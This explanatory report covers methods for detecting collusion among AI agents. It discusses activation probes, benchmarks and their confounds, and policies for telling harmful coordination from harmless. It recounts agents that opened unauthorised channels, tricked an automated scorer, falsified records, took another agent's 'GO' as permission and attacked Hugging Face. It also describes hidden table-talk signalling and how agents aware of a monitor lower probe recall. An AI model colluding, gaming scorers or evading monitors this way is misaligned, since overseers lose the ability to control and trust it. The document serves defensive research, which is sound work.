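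An operator without a group score can still test a suspected channel by running the same job repeatedly, with the channel open in some runs and closed in others. If the results differ, the channel is affecting what the agents do, even if no one can read the messages.

This can take many runs. For GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel's average effect was only 0.29 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs. An operator would need about 74 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive. With ten pairs, the chance is less than 25%. The method also requires a safe copy of the system, because repeated runs on the live system could make real payments to suppliers. Agents may behave differently in the copy if they recognise that they are being tested.

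#### Do the agents' actions depend on each other?

If the operator has only logs, the remaining option is to check whether two agents' actions are more closely linked than their tasks explain. Conditional mutual information measures this in bits:

I(A; B | T) = Σ p(a, b, t) log₂ [ p(a, b | t) / ( p(a | t) p(b | t) ) ]

Here *A* and *B* are the two agents' actions and *T* is the task. The result is zero if, once the task is known, one agent's action gives no information about the other's.

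Suppose the payments agent sometimes pays early and the mail agent sometimes sends no notice. In a hypothetical log of 100 urgent and 100 ordinary invoices, each agent takes its unusual action on 80 of the urgent invoices and 20 of the ordinary ones. If the agents act independently within each group, both actions should occur on about 64 urgent invoices (100 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 4 ordinary ones (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 68 in total. An analyst who ignored urgency would expect only 50 (200 × 0.5 × 0.5) and might mistake the difference for collusion.

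Now suppose the actions coincide on 64 urgent invoices and 15 ordinary ones. The mutual information is zero for the urgent invoices and about 0.29 bits for the ordinary ones, or 0.14 bits on average. The analyst can check whether this could be chance by shuffling the mail agent's choices among the ordinary invoices many times. The shuffled overlap averages 4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so an overlap of 15 would almost never occur by chance.

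The 15 invoices may still have an innocent explanation. They could all come from a supplier that has no email address and gives a discount for early payment. The calculation accounts only for the differences between tasks that the analyst included in *T*. It also relies on a repeated pattern, so it would not detect a single split bill.

Agents that run on the same model may make the same unusual choice without exchanging any information, which makes coordination harder to identify. According to OpenAI, agents in several evaluation runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for their tasks. Many agents turning to the same target is therefore weak evidence of coordination. The jump in participation from about 20% to more than 90%, after one agent had demonstrated a method, is much stronger evidence. An operator can separate the two explanations by running the same agents on the same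 tasks with every shared channel closed. Any correlation that remains in their behavior must come from the model or the tasks.

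## Reading the agents' internal activations

Reading agents' messages works only if they write something revealing, and comparing runs with a channel open and closed takes many repetitions. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may provide more direct evidence. If two agents hide a signal in small talk, the receiver still has to decode it, and a classifier may be able to detect that decoding in the receiver's activations.

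Only someone who runs the model can record its activations. OpenAI could have recorded them for the agents on the July board, but the owners of the German wiki couldn't have. Most companies that rent a model from its developer can't either.

### How researchers train a probe

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained activation probes for collusion in four steps:

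1. They ran groups of agents in which some had secret instructions to collude. At the end of each public message, they recorded the agent's activations at five layers in the middle of the model.
2. They labelled each recording "colluder" or "honest" and kept equal numbers of both.
3. They rescaled every number to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups.
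4. They scaled the list of weights, *d*, to length one. A new agent's score is the sum of its rescaled activations *z*, each multiplied by its weight: s = z · d.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, though a real model has thousands at each layer. If *d* is (0.8, 0.6), an agent with activations (1.5, 1.0) scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.8, and an agent with activations (−0.5, 0.5) scores −0.1. A higher score means the agent's activations more closely resemble those of the colluders in the training data.

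### Combining the agents' scores

An operator also needs a verdict on the group. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of reaching one:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier that combines the average score, two measures of spread and the Deception Split |
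| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that takes all the agents' activations, in order of score |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of agents' activations, without any scores |

Suppose four agents score 1.8, 1.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Peak Suspicion is 1.8 and Deception Split is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6. Now suppose an honest group is discussing a fraud case, and the topic raises all four scores, to 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. Peak Suspicion is still 1.8, but Deception Split falls to 0.2. Deception Split therefore avoids a false alarm in this case, but it assumes that exactly two agents collude.

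### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested these methods on NARCBench, a benchmark they first posted in April 2026. It has three parts, each with four agents per group:

- **Core** has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as choosing which of two patients gets a liver transplant. The researchers ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two colluders, who planned in a private channel before the public discussion. They kept 36 of the 50 collusion runs, discarding those in which the colluders didn't both coordinate and vote as instructed.
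- **Transfer** has 72 runs in six different settings: code review, software deployment, stock recommendations, a shared knowledge base, research reports and news.
- **Stego** has 40 runs of blackjack. One player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary-sounding table talk, using a code that the two agreed in private.

The researchers trained the probes only on Core. When they left each Core field out of training in turn, the best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models. On Stego, the best method reached 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet read the table talk and caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

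Transfer was harder:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

No method was best for every model, and an operator would not know in advance which to choose. Activation Alignment was the best for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for the other three models. The GPT-OSS-20B figures cover only three of the six settings, because every attempt at collusion in the other three settings failed the researchers' checks or ended in a refusal.

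Performance fell further in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents running on Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion on Transfer dropped from 0.84 to 0.51, which is close to chance.

A high AUROC also didn't guarantee that a method would catch most collusion runs at a low false-alarm rate. On Transfer with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 38% is uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.8%.

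### AcMAS

AcMAS, the detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, looks for any departure from normal activations. It takes final-layer activations from normal runs, scales each set to length one and averages them. An agent's score is its distance from this average:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

AcMAS uses a threshold of 0.12, chosen through tests with known attacks, so it flags an agent whose activations point more than about 28 degrees away from the average. Fifty normal runs are enough to compute a good average, and the check adds only a few milliseconds to each response.

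The attacks used disguised malicious prompts, misleading tool results and false memories. Across five tests, AcMAS had an average F1 score of 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked at their own pace. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. G-Safeguard, the graph detector that needs labelled attacks, averaged 0.71 and 0.43 respectively. AcMAS had a false-alarm rate of 4–7%.

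When AcMAS flags an agent, it shifts the agent's activations back toward the average and has it answer again, instead of isolating it. This cut the attack success rate from 85–91% to 2–5%, and the groups still finished 96–100% of their tasks. But a task counted as finished if the group produced any final output, whether or not the answer was right.

In systems that work in rounds, AcMAS keeps updating its average with agents it has classified as normal. An attacker who changes an agent's behaviour slowly enough might therefore shift the average, as can happen with the moving averages of message counts. The paper leaves this problem open.

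### Do the detectors recognise collusion or the order to collude?

In these tests, every misbehaving agent had received a harmful instruction or planted content, and no honest agent had. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) tested this by adding agents that receive the instruction and refuse.

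Rose and colleagues checked for misleading patterns by training a probe to distinguish between two random halves of their honest agents, and it found no difference. That check couldn't settle the question because neither half had received the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios. In each run, or episode, between three and eight agents running on Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders try to get the other, called the target, adopted. The table lists the groups they compared:

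| Group | What some of the agents receive | Episodes |
|---|---|---:|
| Collusion | An instruction to steer the vote secretly, and a private channel if they have partners | 1,000 |
| Refusal | The same instruction and invitation, with a note that they have decided against it | 300 |
| Honest coordination | A private instruction and channel for an honest purpose, such as checking all the evidence | 600 |
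| Open preference | A reason to prefer the target, which they may state openly | 150 |
| Cost pressure | Nothing private; the chair tells everyone that costs favour the target | 150 |
| Lone deceiver | The collusion instruction, without partners | 300 |
| Control | Nothing | 700 |
| Free choice | The collusion instruction, with freedom to accept or refuse | 900 |
| Honest free choice | The honest instruction, with the same freedom | 200 |

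The paper reports a benchmark of 2,500 committee episodes, although these groups add up to 4,300. The benchmark also has 1,476 code-review episodes, in which a board decides whether to accept a change with a hidden flaw, such as a password written into the code.

#### Detecting the outcome

A collusion attempt counts as successful if every colluder votes for the target. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for the target therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detects nothing beforehand. Two language models that read the public discussion also did much worse before the vote (0.67) than after it (0.97).

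Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's Core results have this flaw. This is hard to confirm because Rose and colleagues say in one place that the Core activations came from the three rounds of discussion and in another that they came from the final recommendation. The results below come from before the vote and include the 588 attempts that failed.

#### Detecting the instruction

A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). It did little better at separating colluders from honest coordinators (0.60).

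AcMAS had the same problem. Mohsin and Rahman's version of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but also 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of control agents. They rebuilt the detection step because nobody had released the code, so their version may differ from the original.

The researchers then trained a stronger probe, using refusers, honest coordinators and the other harmless groups as negative examples. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with a score of 1.00. But only the refusers' prompts contained the note about having decided against the plan, so the probe could have relied on that note to separate the two groups.

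The researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and processed the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less on code review, to 0.75, and with two other models on the committee task, to 0.80 and 0.77.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on such shortened contexts. Another comparison avoids this problem by using collusion episodes in which the colluders received the instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted.

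A detector that recognises the instruction can still be useful, because the operator may not know that an attacker has hidden one in an agent's input. But the published detectors would also flag an agent that read the instruction and properly refused.

#### Evidence missing from the public discussion

The probes' large advantage over monitors that read messages also calls for caution, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To estimate how well a text monitor could do, Mohsin and Rahman labelled every agent's public position in every round and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

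The text monitors therefore did badly mostly because the discussion contained little evidence, while the probe could use the instruction. The silent attempts were also less dangerous, making up only 19% of successful attempts.

A classifier without access to the text or the activations separated colluders from control agents with an AUROC of 0.88, using only message length, speaking order, message count and group size. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54.

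### Signs of the decision itself

In the free-choice episodes, every agent with the instruction had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate agents that colluded from agents that refused could not succeed by recognising the prompt. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. After the researchers removed the instruction, it distinguished the original colluders from the refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision.

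This information is too weak for a good alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts to collude. If 10 groups in 10,010 were colluding, it would catch four or five of them and raise 100 false alarms. Its worst false alarms flagged honest coordinators, and training it on more agents that joined the collusion did not help.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested agents that had no instruction to collude. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders and another on replies from honest coordinators. The first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, and the second never did. The stronger probe, which was trained only on agents with instructions, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well (0.991) on messages sent before any colluder had publicly argued for the target.

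This suggests that probes could find a harmful goal that an agent acquired in training. But the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to the style of the colluders' replies instead of a goal. The old alarm threshold also failed. With it, the probe flagged every group with the harmful goal, but also 21% of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies.

In another experiment, the researchers erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations as they wrote. Collusion then succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%, while erasing a random direction made little difference. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman think the direction represents having an active goal more than deciding to pursue it.

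### Agents that know about the probe

Agents may try to evade a probe once they know it exists. When Rose and colleagues told agents they were being evaluated, the average AUROC of Peak Suspicion on the new settings fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. Mohsin and Rahman found a much larger effect with a fixed alarm threshold. Recall fell from 87% to 71% when agents knew about the monitor, and to 55% when colluders also had orders to evade it.

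These results are compatible because if every agent's score drops by the same amount, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but fewer colluders score above the threshold. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Neither study included agents trained to evade the probe, which would be a harder test.

### Finding a group of unknown size

Deception Split works poorly when more than two agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman replaced it with a scan statistic, a method developed for finding unusual clusters on maps. For each possible group of suspects *C*, it calculates how far their average score lies above everyone else's, with an adjustment for group size:

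S(C) = (average inside C − average outside C) / √(1/number inside + 1/number outside)

The group with the highest value becomes the suspect group, and its value becomes the risk score for the whole system. Suppose the agents in the invoice system have these scores: payments 3.0, coordinator 2.6, mail 0.4, records 0.2 and inbox −0.2.

| Suspects | Average inside | Average outside | S(C) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
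| Payments | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| Payments and coordinator | 2.80 | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| Payments, coordinator and mail | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.19 |
| All except inbox | 1.55 | −0.20 | 1.57 |

The method picks the payments agent and the coordinator. Five agents can form 30 groups that leave out at least one agent, but the highest-scoring group of each size always consists of the agents with the highest individual scores. The method therefore needs to check only four groups, one for each size from one to four. This makes the search fast even with thousands of agents.

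Before the vote in the committee episodes, this scan identified exactly which agents were colluding, without being given the number of colluders. But it relied on scores from the stronger probe, so it was probably detecting which agents had received the instruction. It was also slightly worse at detecting whether there was any collusion, catching 76% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% when using the highest single score.

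Like XG-Guard, the scan has trouble when the whole group colludes, because it needs honest agents for comparison. Mohsin and Rahman tested another version that compares each agent with typical scores for honest agents and colluders from the training data, then adds up the evidence from every agent that looks more like a colluder. This version caught 85% of attempts and identified the colluders almost as accurately.

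### Words that colluders have in common

A probe's score does not explain what is wrong. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) tried to translate activations into words. It used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change to activations in the middle of a model would affect the final layer, where the model chooses its next word. The lens produces a list of words that the activations make the model more likely to write, even if it never writes them. Each word corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and the "J-space" consists of activations that a combination of a few of these directions can describe.

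The researchers applied the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on NARCBench. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their top words, compared with 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. The difference was clearest for words related to remorse, which appeared in 51 agents when they were colluding and 3 when they had honest instructions.

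The honest versions never received the collusion instruction, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier ones. Words like "mislead" might reflect the instruction, and an agent about to refuse might also be inclined to write "sorry".

A second experiment provides better evidence that agents use these representations. In the blackjack game, the researchers swapped the directions for "hot" and "negative" inside the player receiving the signal. The player then read 57% of negative counts as hot, compared with 2% before the swap. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect.

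Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for words that two agents share but the others lack. Suppose a word related to hiding things makes up 16% of agent A's J-space, 9% of B's, 1% of C's and none of D's. The overlap between A and B is √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. The four overlaps between this pair and the other agents average 0.0175, and subtracting that from 0.12 gives the pair a score of about 0.10 for that word. J-PACT averages these scores over words, layers and turns, then reports the pair with the highest result.

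| NARCBench part | NARCBench probe, AUROC | J-PACT, AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Core | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Stego | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Transfer | 0.729 | 0.519 |

These are averages over four models. J-PACT does nearly as well as the probe on Core and Stego, but it is close to chance on Transfer. It assumes that all the agents run on the same model and have the same role, because two honest agents with related jobs will have words in common. It would suit a committee better than the invoice system. In a group of four, it can divide the agents into the two pairs but can't identify which pair is colluding.

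### Collusion that nobody ordered

The agents on the July board had no instruction to collude, so the most relevant tests are those where collusion develops by itself. Rose and colleagues ran one such test, in which two agents check each other's work but a bug prevents them from exchanging enough information to do it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Sorted Concatenation detected these rounds with an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment with 0.64, while the other three methods were at chance.

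The agents put their coordination into words in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may simply have judged the work badly.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their stronger probe on a different set of runs from a similar setup, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89 because the agents in those runs discussed the collusion openly. An operator relying only on the probe would have missed collusion that was obvious from the messages.

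All this evidence comes from simulations, mostly with models much smaller than those at the leading companies. AcMAS appeared at a major conference, but the other three papers are preprints.

### A checklist for testing detectors

Mohsin and Rahman turn their controls into a list of checks for any collusion detector, including one that reads messages:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score episodes before the outcome, and include failed attempts | The detector relies on the result |
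| Include agents that receive the instruction and refuse | It recognises the instruction |
| Remove the instruction and score the same messages again | It relies on the wording of the instruction or refusal |
| Compare agents that chose differently under the same prompt | It responds to the prompt instead of the choice |
| Try a classifier that uses only details such as message length and speaking order | The test is easy without reading text or activations |
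| Estimate the best result possible from the public messages | Text monitors lost because they lacked evidence |
| Test a goal trained into the model, without an instruction | The detector works only on agents with instructions |
| Report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with enough harmless cases | A high AUROC hides a poor alarm |
| Set and test the threshold with new wordings and tasks | The promised false-alarm rate does not hold |

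The operator could plant a forged email in a test copy of the invoice system that asks the payments agent and the coordinator to split large bills. Some runs would end in a split payment and others in a refusal. If the detector flagged both equally often, the operator would know that it was reacting to the email. The test should also include runs where the two agents arrange a legitimate instalment plan, because honest coordination caused the worst false alarms for the probe trained on free choices.

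## Telling harmful coordination from harmless

Harmless coordination causes false alarms in every kind of detector, not only activation probes, because agents that cooperate well behave in similar ways whatever their goal. They divide the work, open side channels, abbreviate their messages, share files and sometimes all become busy at once.

OpenAI trains its frontier models to cooperate. With an approved collaboration tool, a model can launch a few subagents, give each a part of the task and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes this training led its agents to improvise communication channels, because they had learned that working together helps and kept doing it when the tool was unavailable. If so, approved and unapproved coordination come from the same habits and probably look similar in a log.

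### Why the signals are ambiguous

The July message board had all of these features, and several of them had a dull explanation as well as a harmful use.

Agents on the board divided up the work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some looked for exploits, others searched for credentials, and others concentrated on communication. An approved team on a large programming job would also split into specialists.

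The board also had personal mailboxes, which were directories where agents could leave notes for a particular agent. Wijk and colleagues counted 19,504 messages that used them. The mailboxes looked like private channels, but one of the agents that invented them did so because the main list had grown too long to use, and another agent copied the idea after looking inside a mailbox that wasn't its own.

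Agents began signing messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and 429 messages carried signatures. A signature proves who wrote a message without hiding the text. Still, one of the early signers was coordinating attacks, and the investigators think it adopted signing as a reliable way to tell other agents to stop or go ahead.

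The agents' shorthand is just as hard to interpret. The first message on the main board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which looks like a code. The agent that wrote it was asking for ideas about a software bug whose output no other part of the program used, and had to fit the request into a directory name. Other agents often understood such messages with very little context, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

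Most of the files the investigators decoded were compressed archives, which software teams exchange all the time. The burst of activity on 11 July happened partly because hundreds of agents were joining the attack on Hugging Face, but also because OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, which would normally increase traffic.

### Four questions

To interpret these signals, an overseer needs to ask:

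- Had the operator approved the channel?
- Had the operator approved the purpose?
- Did the agents hide anything, and from whom?
- Who bore the effect?

Approval has to come from somebody entitled to give it. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if it had received permission. An overseer can't treat that agent's belief that it was authorised as evidence of what OpenAI had approved.

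Two subagents that exchange messages the rest of their team never sees also aren't necessarily hiding anything, because the operator can still read those messages. In July, the agents left their plans on a board that OpenAI could have read, but some of them tried to falsify the records of their actions. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they were falsifying records to trick the automated scorer, not people.

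### Five cases

The simplest case is an approved team. A user asks for a large task, and a model launches subagents through the official tool.

Now suppose the invoice system runs several inbox agents on busy days. The tool that extracts text fails on one supplier's scans unless the agent rotates the page first. One agent saves this tip among the extracted invoices, where the others find it. The operator lets the agents write there only to store invoices.

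Agents on the July board initially gave each other honest help. Wijk and colleagues found that most messages in the first hours were about producing valid solutions to the agents' tasks. Some agents with the same task formed teams to solve it as intended, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

Agents on the German wiki pooled answers. The site collusion.wiki calls this collusion, defined as cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way the developers did not intend. That definition also covers the honest help in July and, arguably, the tip about rotating scans.

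The last case is the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | Channel approved? | Purpose approved? | Anything hidden? | Who bore the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved subagent team | Yes | Yes | No | The user who asked for the work |
| Tip about a broken tool | No | Yes | No | The clerk, who gets the invoices sooner |
| Honest help on a test | No | Partly | No | OpenAI, whose test no longer measured agents working alone |
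| Pooled answers | No | No | No, the posts were public | OpenAI's task and the wiki's moderators |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | No | Yes | Hugging Face |

No single column sorts all five cases. An overseer who asks only about the channel will treat the tip about scans like the attack. Purpose separates those two, but it groups pooled answers with the attack and leaves honest help unclear. If the overseer looks only for concealment, pooled answers seem as innocent as the approved team. Effect is the best guide to a case's seriousness, but it doesn't distinguish the tip from approved work, and the overseer may not learn about it until the damage is done.

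Channel and effect together separate all five, but only because the agents happened to pool their answers on someone else's website. If they had used one of OpenAI's own servers, channel and effect would not distinguish pooling answers from honest help, and the overseer would also have to ask about purpose.

An approved channel doesn't make coordination safe either, since the two agents that split the 9,600-dollar bill were allowed to message each other.

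#### When one case turns into another

The July board moved between rows of the table as its messages changed. In its first hours the agents were giving honest help, but by 10 July most messages concerned ways to trick the scorer, and by the afternoon of 11 July most concerned the attack. A reviewer's correct assessment from those first hours would have been wrong two days later.

Agents using the same channel can behave differently from one another. OpenAI quotes some that saw the attack on the board, called it unethical and refused to take part. In another exchange, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. One vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). A count of coordination messages would include that veto, so the overseer has to judge each agent's actions as well as the group's.

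### A flat total that hid a change

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. It trains and sells systems in which agents talk to one another. It objects to the July traffic because the agents had separate tasks and communicated outside the tool it had provided.

OpenAI's review of one training run found that severe cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during the run while the overall rate stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the content of communication matters more than its quantity.

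OpenAI's report gives no figures for either rate in its text, and its chart shows the severe cases on an expanded scale. The sharp rise may therefore have started from near zero. OpenAI also describes improvised channels in training as rare. The result comes from one run and may not apply to others.

Even so, it exposes a weakness in detectors that count messages. Suppose an operator examines 1,000 runs early in training and finds 20 with unauthorised messages, one of them severe. Later, it examines another 1,000 and again finds 20, but eight are severe. A detector that tracks only the total would miss this rise in severe cases. If severe cases were independent and their true rate were still one per 1,000 runs, eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times.

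The second detector needs something to label the severe cases, and labelling errors make the trend harder to see. If the labeller catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly marks 10% of the others as severe, then a rise from 1 severe case in 20 early in training to 8 in 20 later will be reported, on average, as a rise from 2.8 (0.9 + 1.9) to 8.4 (7.2 + 1.2). An eightfold increase would look like a threefold one. The operator would still notice this increase, but might miss a smaller change.

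### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competition law has a similar problem, because rival firms often do the same thing without agreeing to, as when they all raise prices after their costs go up. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had all refused to supply new films to a suburban cinema in Baltimore. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove an agreement, since each distributor had its own commercial reasons to prefer cinemas in the centre. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) extended this reasoning to the start of a lawsuit, so a plaintiff can't proceed just by describing parallel conduct and asserting a conspiracy.

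Courts therefore look for further evidence, known as "plus factors". In *In re Flat Glass Antitrust Litigation* (2004), a federal appeals court listed three: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and the kind of evidence a traditional conspiracy leaves, such as secret contacts. It warned that in a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that firms take their rivals' actions into account.

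Acting against self-interest is a useful sign among agents too. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked their own tasks for the July board. One let others persuade it to end its run even though it had a very large budget left. An agent working only on its own task would have no reason to do this. However, this agent sacrificed less than it appeared to, because it thought the scorer would probably disqualify it anyway.

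An older case shows how firms can agree without speaking to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make competing cinemas charge higher minimum prices. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew the others had received the same proposal. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had joined a conspiracy by going along with a plan they knew called for joint action.

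Agents can coordinate through a message board in much the same way. OpenAI reports that one agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared to copy data from Hugging Face, and they did. A detector looking only for two-way conversations could miss this, but the public request and the change in behaviour that followed are strong evidence of coordination.

AI agents differ from rival firms in two important ways. Identical conduct is at least somewhat surprising among rival firms, which have different owners, managers and information, but not among agents running on the same model. And competition investigators usually try to establish whether firms agreed, because agreeing on prices is itself the offence, whereas an operator may want its agents to agree. Plus factors can help show that agents coordinated, but they can't show that the coordination was harmful.

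### Campaigns and activists

Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty with groups of accounts. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021), Pacheco, Hui and colleagues link accounts that share unusual behaviour, such as posting the same images, using hashtags in the same order or being active at the same times. Clusters of linked accounts are likely to be coordinated. This approach could also find agents on unrelated tasks that keep opening the same obscure page.

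People who organise a protest share images and hashtags and deliberately post at the same time, as disinformation campaigns do. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), Vargas, Emami and Traynor trained a classifier to distinguish disinformation campaigns on Twitter from legitimate communities, using statistics about how accounts coordinated each day. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it had been trained on. The score fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because of more false alarms.

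Operators should expect a similar drop when they move a detector from the agent teams it was trained on to new ones. A new approved team may coordinate in ways that appeared only in attacks during training.

Facebook's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which it explained publicly in 2018, targets groups that mislead people about who they are or what they are doing, so activists can still organise under their own names. Looking for deception works less well with agents, since many agents on the German wiki included OpenAI's name in their own but were still pooling answers without permission.

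An operator also has advantages that social-media researchers lack. It launched the agents, knows which of them are supposed to work together, and can often read their reasoning. Wrongly pausing a run also does less harm than removing a real protest group from a platform, which silences people. The operator loses only some time and computing power, unless someone urgently depends on the result.

### Ban the channel or judge the purpose?

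One policy is to treat every unapproved channel as a violation, whatever the agents use it for. Competition law treats price fixing similarly. In *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court explained that some agreements are unlawful without any inquiry into the harm they caused, partly because such inquiries are long and complicated. Courts judge most other agreements by their purpose and effect, following *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918).

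The best argument for a channel rule is the note of 12 May in which an agent asked for a missing file. The agent hid nothing and harmed nobody, so a reviewer judging by purpose and effect would probably not have flagged the note. But it showed that agents in separate sandboxes could reach one another, and sixty days later agents used a successor to that channel to attack Hugging Face. A channel rule would have flagged the note without anyone having to predict the attack.

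However, the rule flags tips like the one on rotating scans, and it would flag an agent that used the board only to object. According to OpenAI, improvised channels in training often began when one agent found something another had written as a memory aid for itself or to test a system, so the operator also has to decide when a leftover file counts as a message. If agents have no approved way to report a broken tool, the rule may stop them from sharing the fix and leave the operator unaware of the fault.

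OpenAI is trying to remove some of the innocent reasons for breaking such a rule by expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The other policy, judging by purpose and effect, tolerates the tip about scans and can catch the split bill, which a channel rule would miss. But purposes are hard to pin down. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment:

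| Apparent reason | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Many agents had several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. None of these reasons justified breaking into another company, so a reviewer could have condemned the attack without deciding which reason applied. In less extreme cases, a monitor might accept "helping other agents" as a good purpose and overlook an agent's other reasons.

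Monitors can also miss coordination in a channel they are allowed to read. In simulations described in *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that monitors reading whole conversations missed many cases of agents identifying one another as partners. A channel rule would not have helped, because the agents used a channel open to everyone in the simulation. Kaushik and colleagues say tests should check whether a monitor can detect such exchanges without regularly flagging legitimate collaboration.

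To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that in one day agents have 2,000 exchanges through approved channels, five of them harmful, and 200 through unapproved channels, ten of them harmful. In this example, a monitor that assesses exchanges by their purpose and effect catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Policy | Alerts | Harmful exchanges caught, of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|
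| Flag every unapproved channel | 200 | 10 |
| Judge every exchange by purpose and effect | 121 | 12 |
| Flag unapproved channels and judge approved ones | 304 | 14 |

The combination catches most but produces more than twice as many alerts as judging purpose alone. The figures also depend on the operator seeing every unapproved channel, which is unrealistic when agents can leave messages in directory names.

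A channel rule makes most sense where agents are meant to be isolated. OpenAI says it intends agents to remain isolated in most of its training and evaluation settings, so any deliberate message between separate runs there is worth investigating, even if it is friendly. In a business system like the invoice example, agents have to communicate constantly, so the operator also needs to judge what they are doing through approved channels.

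Operators can respond differently to different violations. They can treat the tip about scans as a fault report, rerun a test in which agents helped one another, and stop an attack at once. OpenAI is developing escalation rules that base the response on severity. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders could let the run continue without showing that the message board was harmless. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false, but only if OpenAI had classified a board full of requests for help as most severe.

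## Setting thresholds and acting on alerts

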